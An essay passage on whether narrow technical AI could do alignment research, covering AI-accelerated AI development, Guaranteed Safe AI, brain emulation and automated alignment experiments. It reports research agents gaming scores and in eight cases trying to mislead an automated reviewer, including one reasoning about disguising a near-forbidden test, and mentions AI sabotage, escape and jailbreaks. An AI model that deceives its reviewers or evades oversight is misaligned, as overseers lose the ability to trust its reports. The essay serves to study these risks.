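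AI development also requires judgement that is hard to score, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. To test its models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this kind of judgement, but Anthropic's researchers still seem better at it overall.

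### Technology and philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has made a broader version of this argument in essays since 2018. He worries that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, and that people will gain enormous powers before they know how to use them well.

Some of the questions he has in mind are part of alignment. Developers who want an AI to act on people's values have to decide what those values are, whether to follow what people want now or what they would want after more thought, and how to treat people who don't exist yet. An AI that followed instructions perfectly could still act on a mistaken answer to one of these questions on a huge scale, perhaps irreversibly.

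Engineers can often test an idea by building it, but philosophers have no comparable test, and they don't agree on what makes a philosophical answer correct or how people recognise one. This makes it hard for developers to collect correct answers to train an AI on. An AI might learn to produce arguments that people find convincing, but these may not be good arguments, as in the transit example.

A narrow technical AI would make the imbalance worse. It might help with the mathematical parts of philosophy, such as decision theory, but most questions about values involve people.

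There are two reasons to be less worried. Some philosophical questions have been open for more than two thousand years, so a few extra decades before powerful AI might not settle them. And the more urgent parts of alignment may not depend on answering them, since developers don't need a complete theory of ethics to want an AI that doesn't lie to them or sabotage their work. Wei Dai's argument is stronger for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as how a dominant power should shape the long-term future.

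### How AI has helped to build AI

Google has used AI to improve its own chips and AI training. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini models generate changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

DeepMind reported that a program AlphaEvolve wrote to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It proposed removing unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the engineers adopted the change after checking it.

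These gains are valuable to a company as large as Google, but they are a small part of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that training algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers would achieve a 1% saving in a little over three days.

Some of DeepMind's narrower systems have done similar work. AlphaTensor learned to multiply matrices by playing a mathematical game, with no human text. In 2022 it found methods that multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster than the usual methods did on particular chips. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. Google has also used AlphaChip, which arranges the components of a chip, for several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers have disputed how much better its layouts are. So a system can help build AI without knowing anything about people,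 as Hubinger feared.

Anthropic makes the largest claims, and they are about Claude, a general-purpose model. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster.

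Anthropic warns that the 52-fold improvement on this test depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative and shows rapid improvement at an automatically scored task.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, recommended that the company survey more people and give them more detailed answer choices. Anthropic has found that its engineers can't review code as fast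 as Claude writes it, so review now delays some of the work.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company built it from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work at the highest level, which requires no human involvement.

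The index describes who does the work, so Claude could lead a quarter of it without speeding up progress by the same proportion. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. All of these figures come from Anthropic.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

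If AI helps people build better AI, and the better AI helps them more, progress could keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it would continue without growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. They estimate in three steps what this would take.

1. **From research to algorithms.** Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more research eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
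2. **From algorithms to capabilities.** A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **From capabilities to research.** A higher score makes researchers more productive. There is almost no direct evidence of how much.

Multiplying the steps together gives a threshold of about 15% for the third. If each extra point on the index raises research productivity by that much, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point, so each gain leads to another of the same size. Below that threshold, each gain is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades.

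To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Workers' productivity also overstates the effect on research, because research depends on computing power as well.

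However, the estimate averages over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The next table recalculates the threshold from several estimates that the paper reviews, keeping the other numbers the same.

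| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, so the calculation is weak evidence that one hasn't begun. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists described their estimates as "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

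It might also be hard to notice when an acceleration becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. An epidemic can be growing while cases are still few, and similarly AI progress could pass the threshold before anybody sees it speed up. Progress can also be fast without passing the threshold, for example because of larger investment.

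Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. A narrow technical AI could therefore keep the loop going without understanding people, and AI might become very good at mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry while improving slowly at everything else. Alignment would fall behind if it depends on broad capabilities.

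The narrow loop could also stall. By Amdahl's law, if AI could improve only half the work of training, training would become at most twice as efficient. Researchers may also run out of computing power for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory training, and the rest to the final training of its models.

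An AI that worked on chips and energy as well as software could relieve some of these shortages. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. The result suggests that a little automation outside software could make a large difference, although the date is not a realistic forecast, as with other models that give infinite growth. Hubinger's STEM AI would work in several of these fields at once, but people would still have to build the chip factories and power stations, so its effect on *c* might take years to appear.

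### How much of the acceleration goes to safety?

None of these estimates gives *a* and *c* separately. Cunningham and colleagues have no separate term for alignment research in their equations, although they warn that faster progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic's survey combined employees from all its research teams, and its 26% figure covers AI research and development as a whole.

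Anthropic has published one breakdown that separates safety from its other AI research. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the research that AI itself was driving, safety's share was about 12%.

The higher share for AI-driven research is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that Anthropic doesn't reserve Claude for making AI more capable. But the press accounts differ on what the figure covers. Raj and Mint call it safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it safety monitoring. If much of it went to watching the roughly 30,000 AI agents working at Anthropic at any one time, it would protect the company from its current systems without necessarily helping anyone learn to align later ones.

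Computing power is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of staff time without using as much computing power as training a leading model. A share of spending also doesn't measure how much faster the work became. To estimate *a* and *c*, a company could ask its safety and capabilities teams separately how long similar projects took with and without AI. It would still have to decide what counts as progress in alignment, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

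### Choosing what to speed up

The usual remedy for this kind of imbalance is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Society would try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the order of inventions matters more than the overall speed of progress. He reasons that physical limits will eventually stop growth, so faster progress only lets humanity reach the same end point sooner, whereas the wrong order might prevent humanity from reaching it.

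The owner of a narrow technical AI could apply this by using it to develop vaccines, sensors that detect new viruses and software that attackers can't break into, but not AI chips or training algorithms. Hubinger similarly proposed that developers concentrate STEM AI on technologies that might help with alignment.

Suppose that without restrictions the AI would give *c* = 5 and *a* = 2. With the earlier values of *A* and *C*, researchers would finish 20% of the alignment work in time. If careful choices reduced *c* to 1.5 and left *a* at 2, they would finish 67%, compared with 50% without the AI.

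Keeping *c* low takes more than leaving a few subjects off a list, because many protective inventions also have uses in AI.

| Problem | Protective use | How it could speed up AI |
|---|---|---|
| New materials | Better sensors for viruses | Better chips |
| Cheap energy | Less pollution, more clean water | Power for data centres |
| Matrix algorithms | Faster models of how diseases spread | Faster training |
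| Software verification | Fewer flaws for attackers to use | More reliable code for AI developers |

A person who approved problems for the AI would have to recognise in advance which solutions could speed up AI development. AlphaTensor's game, for example, would look like pure mathematics to someone who didn't know how neural networks work. The owner could keep some results secret, but a cheap source of energy does little good unless other people can use it.

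Anthropic has tried to restrict a general-purpose model in this way. According to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), recent models could speed up their own development, so Anthropic introduced measures that make Claude less effective at helping to build leading language models, including work on training infrastructure and chip design. One critic complained that users might never know when Claude had stopped helping them. Another, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, argued that if a company wants AI to slow down and has the best model, it should also prevent its own staff from using that model for this work.

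Howard's objection would apply equally to the owner of a narrow technical AI. If the owner restricts only its customers, it slows its rivals and may speed itself up. If it also restricts itself, it gives up some of the AI's most profitable uses, and a rival with a similar system could still design the chips. In the example above, a single such rival would bring *c* back up to 5 and the finished share back down to 20%.

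## Could a narrow technical AI do alignment research?

A narrow technical AI that sped up AI development would be less worrying if it could speed up alignment research just as much. Hubinger argued that it couldn't, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. STEM AI is safe because it never thinks about people, so using it for alignment research would remove that safeguard.

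This argument is convincing if every alignment problem involves people, but alignment research ranges from proving theorems about learning algorithms to asking patients what they want from a medical chatbot. A system with no model of humans could work on the theorems without learning anything about people.

### Five kinds of alignment research

| Kind of research | Example | Does it need a human model? |
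|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Proving how an ideal reasoner would handle uncertainty | No, except to choose which questions matter |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | Finding the part of a network that produces a false answer | Not to find patterns, but often to say what they mean |
| Training methods | Making a model less likely to flatter its users | Not for the algorithm, but usually for the examples |
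| Evaluation of behaviour | Testing whether a model deceives customers | Usually |
| Deciding what people want | Choosing when an AI should refuse a request | Yes |

Mathematical theory is the kind of alignment research that best suits a narrow AI. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how a program could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, such as the claim that the billionth digit of pi is a 7. Neither the problem nor the proof involves people. People still have to choose which theorems are worth proving, but they can then give the AI only the mathematics.

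Much interpretability work is statistics. A narrow AI could search a network's activity for patterns, switch one off and measure how the output changes. But the networks that most need inspecting are general-purpose models, which contain a lot of knowledge about people. A narrow AI could report that the pattern behind emergent misalignment affects many answers, but someone else would have to notice that the pattern responds to quotations from villains. If the AI did come to understand such a network thoroughly, it would pick up much of the network's knowledge about people.

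Training methods combine an algorithm with examples and a measure of success. A narrow AI could improve the algorithm but would have more trouble with the examples. Training a model not to flatter people, for instance, requires examples of people stating mistaken beliefs.

A computer can check whether a coding agent deleted a file without permission or contacted a forbidden server, so a narrow AI could help design such tests. Testing whether a model would deceive a customer is less mechanical, because someone has to invent a believable customer and notice when an answer is misleading.

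Deciding what people want requires knowledge of people. For example, developers might have to decide whether a medical assistant should tell a frightened patient the odds of survival before the patient asks. A narrow AI could work out what follows from a rule someone else wrote, but it would have no basis for proposing a sensible one.

STEM AI could do parts of the first three kinds of research, so Hubinger's claim that it can't do alignment work is too strong. But the last two kinds determine what the others should aim for, since a training method is good only if it moves a model towards behaviour that people want. People or another AI would therefore have to direct a narrow AI's alignment research.

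### Work that is hard to check

Some alignment work requires no knowledge of people but is still hard to give to an AI, because nobody can tell whether the AI has done it well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it.

| How people check the work | Example from alignment | How well this has worked |
|---|---|---|
| A number goes up or down | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests | Very well |
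| Experiments and mathematics ("normal science") | Altering part of a network to test a theory of what it does | Well, with clear progress and wide agreement |
| Thinking and arguing ("conceptual research") | Judging a plan for controlling an AI that doesn't exist yet | Poorly, with lasting disagreement |

This classification depends on how people can check an idea, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research.

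Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental side of alignment. Researchers can examine every number inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. He would automate this work first and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, one AI could argue for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one, and researchers could measure how often a judge who didn't know the answer chose correctly. Such methods may be of limited use. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge a new result in string theory, even if they divided the task into small pieces and listened to AIs debate it.

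Mistakes are also more dangerous in alignment research. If an AI makes an error in capabilities research, a training run may fail and the developers can try again, but an error in the argument that a powerful system is safe might leave nobody able to do so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that capabilities research can ultimately be checked by whether it produces revenue, or chips and electricity, while alignment research has no such check.

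Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues gave a similar warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026). They considered a plan in which developers both build AI agents to do experimental alignment work and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing other goals. Even if the agents were honest, they argued, the work includes so many hard-to-supervise tasks that it could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment. Developers might then release a misaligned system by accident.

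A narrow AI that had never learned what reviewers find persuasive might be less likely to fool them, but they could still miss its unintentional errors. The safest task to give it would be one like formal proof, which needs no model of humans and produces output that a computer can check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes requiring developers of powerful AI to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Testing alone can't provide one, because testers may miss a fault or the world may change. For example, a self-driving car might cover a million miles without an accident, then become less safe as other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

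Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

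The verifier may be able to check each plan or program the AI produces, so no one has to understand the AI itself. This approach suits a narrow AI, which could supply a design together with a proof.

A warehouse robot gives a small example. Its specification is that it must never be moving while it touches a person. If *d*(*t*) is the distance from the robot to the nearest person at time *t*, and *v*(*t*) is the robot's speed, this becomes:

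for every time *t*, if *d*(*t*) = 0, then *v*(*t*) = 0

In the world model, the robot travels at 2 metres per second. It takes half a second to react, then slows by 2 metres per second every second. People can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot therefore needs 1.5 seconds to stop, during which it travels 2 metres and a person walking towards it can cover 3 metres. If it begins to stop whenever somebody comes within 5 metres, and stays still until they leave, the verifier can prove that it meets the specification.

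This world model allows for every path a person could take, without predicting which one they will choose. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour in general, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that was both accurate and easy to understand, and such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

But knowing so little about people makes the robot less useful. Somebody running at 6 metres per second would cover 9 metres while the robot stopped, so to allow for runners it would have to react to anyone within 11 metres. In a busy warehouse it would hardly ever move. A robot that could tell who was about to run could safely go closer to everyone else, but it would need a model of human behaviour.

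The specification is also incomplete. The robot could obey it and still block a fire exit or drop a crate on somebody's foot. The engineers could add a rule against each of these, but only because they know how people get hurt and what people do in a fire.

Even a complete specification would be only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

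(1 − ε)^*n*

Suppose the robot's controller makes ten decisions a second. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee falls to about 37% after a million steps, or 28 hours. To keep it at 99.9% for the same period, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

A specification for a chatbot would be much harder to write than one for a robot, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". At level 4, neural networks connect human concepts to physical states in the world. Those networks would have to learn the concepts from people, which is the part of alignment that STEM AI had to avoid, so a narrow AI couldn't supply them.

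A safety specification doesn't always require a model of human minds, though. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one that limits how harmful the molecules from an automated medical laboratory could be. A narrow AI could work with this specification if it understood human cells, because it can know how a poison affects the liver without knowing what people believe or want.

Critics might say that the world is too complicated for any of this to work. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. Even if an AI had an accurate world model, people might not be able to understand and check it.

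### Better proofs and safer software

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from ByteDance and the start-up Harmonic each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems, although ByteDance's system needed extra time for the fifth. Later that year, the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had taken three weeks to finish a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, a project on which mathematicians had already spent about 18 months. In early 2026, Gauss helped complete a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proof of which sphere packing is densest in eight dimensions.

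These systems use language models, so they aren't narrow in Hubinger's sense. They also had precise statements to prove, which nobody has for the safety of an AI assistant.

Better proof-writing could help more with ordinary software. In 2009, engineers announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. If a narrow AI could do the same in a few days, developers could verify much more of the software that confines their AI systems and controls what those systems can reach. That would make it harder for an AI to escape while researchers studied it, though it would not make the AI better aligned.

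### Whole-brain emulation

Hubinger's example of how STEM AI might help with alignment was whole-brain emulation. Developers would use the narrow AI to build a machine that runs a copy of a person who already understands people, so the AI would not need to understand them itself.

The usual plan for emulating a brain is to preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces the neurons and their connections across the images. Researchers also need a mathematical model of how each kind of neuron behaves and a computer powerful enough to simulate all the neurons together. All of this is technical work that a narrow AI might speed up.

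In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. AI did most of the tracing, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many, so at the same rate people would need about 20 million person-years to correct a human map. Better tracing software would therefore save an enormous amount of labour. Data storage would still be a problem, since images of one cubic millimetre of human brain take up about 1.4 petabytes and a whole brain is more than a million times larger.

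A map of the connections also doesn't show how the brain works. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but researchers still can't simulate everything it does. The images show where neurons meet, but not exactly how strongly each one affects the next or how that changes as the animal learns. To find out, researchers would have to experiment on living tissue. A better AI could plan those experiments, but it couldn't do without them.

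If emulation worked, it would have a large advantage over building an AI researcher from nothing, because an emulated person would already have human values and nobody would have to specify them. Carlsmith notes that other ways of improving human researchers, such as brain implants, still depend on slow biological brains that nobody can copy. Emulations could run faster than people and in large numbers, as in Arbital's plan.

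There are several reasons to doubt that emulating human experts would solve the problem. Carlsmith thinks most versions of this plan would require AI developers to hold back considerably while the technology was being developed, and that it would be unwise to count on it. He also points out that anyone who thinks AI systems as good as the best human experts couldn't solve alignment would have to explain why emulated experts could. Research on emulation might also speed up AI before it produced any emulations, because a partial understanding of the brain could suggest better AI designs. And an emulated person who lived through centuries of thought might not keep their original values.

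Emulation also makes it harder to keep a narrow AI ignorant of human psychology. The AI would learn nothing about psychology from a neuron, but a working emulation would be the most detailed human model ever built, so developers would have to give the AI only small pieces of tissue and run the complete brain elsewhere. People would then have to talk to the emulation to check whether it was still the same person. A narrow AI might therefore build most of the technology without a human model, as Hubinger suggested, but it would probably take too long unless something else slowed AI development.

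### Drexler's specialists

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes a way to use very capable AI without giving it much knowledge of the world. Drexler imagined that AI had learned to improve itself, that nobody understood how it worked, and that the risks had no complete solution. He expected people to use such systems anyway, so he looked for a safer way to do it.

He proposed first asking the AI to rewrite itself to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. MDL, or minimum description length, is the length of the shortest complete description of a system. Facts take up space, so a system under pressure to be small would drop those it could learn again later. It would drop Chinese vocabulary, for example, which takes a lot of space and which nobody could work out without seeing some Chinese. Detailed plans for the outside world would tend to disappear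 for the same reason. The result would be a very capable learner that knew almost nothing, somewhat like an infant.

Developers would then make copies and teach each one a single subject, such as theorem proving or chip design. They could record everything they taught each copy. After each task, they could restore the copy to an earlier saved state to erase anything it had learned during the task. Like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a restored copy could still use facts supplied during a task, but it couldn't accumulate them over many tasks.

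A narrow specialist can solve only part of most problems, so Drexler proposed combining several. One specialist would talk to users in a limited form of ordinary language, translate their requests for the others and explain the results. Only this specialist would need to know how people talk. He warned that combining safe systems could still produce a dangerous one, and that it may be hard to judge how much a system could infer from the little it had learned.

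Drexler listed the possibility of applying these problem-solvers to "the problem of managing superintelligence" as one of the benefits. This is close to the use of STEM AI that Hubinger ruled out. A group of specialists in mathematics, logic and computer science could work on proofs, secure software and the statistical side of interpretability. But decisions about what the larger system should do would still have to come from outside.

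Drexler's proposal also depends on his assumption that AI would learn to improve itself before it became dangerous, and so would not resist or sabotage the process. A system that was already working against its developers might produce a small learner that served the system's purposes. Drexler thought developers could avoid this by going back to a harmless earlier version and starting again, but they would need to know which version was harmless.

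### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The AI systems that have actually done alignment research are general-purpose models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report the largest experiment so far of this kind. Working with Anthropic, they used Claude Opus 4.8 to build research agents and asked them to correct ten faults in small open-weight models:

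- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick, known as a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one powerful chip. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions.

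Chen and colleagues scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. For example, if training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap. They combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so that a method couldn't win by improving on one test alone. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

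For each of the ten faults, the agents found methods that worked. The best-scoring method for each fault also improved the model on a test hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues found that selected methods also improved models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the retrained models nearly always behaved better than the originals.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

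The comparison favoured the agents. They could test a method, see the score and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would usually put the highest score more than two standard deviations above the average. For three of the seven faults, every human idea either failed to improve the combined score or damaged the model's other abilities. A researcher who could have run a few experiments might have noticed this and fixed it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the tests, let agents search for methods and then refine the best ones.

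That division of labour could be cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. One researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

They also gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 groups that chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need help choosing a method. But people had already done the harder work of deciding which behaviours were faults and building tests for them.

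In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set of around 2,400 examples brought the early version's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

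All of these faults belong to Carlsmith's easiest category, where success can be measured with a number. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. For a new kind of misalignment, agents would have no test score to improve, and some faults might appear only after an AI had worked independently for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment could fall behind capabilities even if agents researched both.

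### Two open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. An agent worked on each question for six days, and the original paper's authors then reviewed its answer as they would a conference submission. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

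One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
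| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. They gave up promising ideas after small tests and spent less than half their budgets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

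A narrow AI wouldn't necessarily have done better. The question about tables has almost nothing to do with people, yet it got the lower score. The agents' main difficulty seems to have been knowing which ideas deserved more work, which is a problem in any science. Removing their model of humans wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse if AI systems learn research judgement largely by reading how scientists reason.

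Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. But Carlsmith's analysis would predict the contrast with Chen and colleagues' agents, which also used Claude Opus 4.8. The same model did well when it could use a test to check its progress and badly when it had to judge its progress itself.

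### The missing safety property

None of these experiments shows that a system with the safety property Hubinger wanted could do alignment research. Claude can research flattery and deception partly because it knows what they are. It can also use that knowledge against the people and programs that supervise it.

Chen and colleagues saw this on a small scale. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most, an agent only resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. One agent, whose idea was very close to a forbidden test, reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the attempts to mislead the reviewer produced one of the three best methods for a fault. Still, Kumar and Garrabrant expected this kind of behaviour from an AI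 that understands how others will judge its work.

Carlsmith accepts that alignment research exposes an AI to more dangerous subjects than most science does, including human psychology and computer security. He thinks the extra risk is worth taking, because leading models have already learned about these subjects from the internet and would still have that knowledge if developers refused to use them for alignment. To get the full benefit of keeping an AI ignorant of these subjects, developers would have to train a different kind of system from the start, and probably persuade their rivals to wait for it.

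Developers could instead have a person or a general-purpose model define a fault and build a test for it, then have a narrow AI search for a better training algorithm using only the test scores. Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this might work. Their agents never saw the test questions, and in one comparison the mathematical objective used in training mattered more than the data. But the agents, unlike the narrow AI, knew what each test was about and had read the research on it. If a general-purpose model built the tests, it would also need supervision. People would entrust less of the work to that model, but they would still need to trust it.

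Researchers could measure how much a narrow AI would lose by repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with the meaning removed. They could replace every word in the training data with a random number, hide the names of the faults and tests, and give the agents only scores. If the agents still closed most of the gap, the search for training methods would require much less understanding of people than Hubinger assumed. The agents would still be general-purpose models that had learned to reason from human writing, so the test would show what the task requires but not whether a system trained without such writing could do it.
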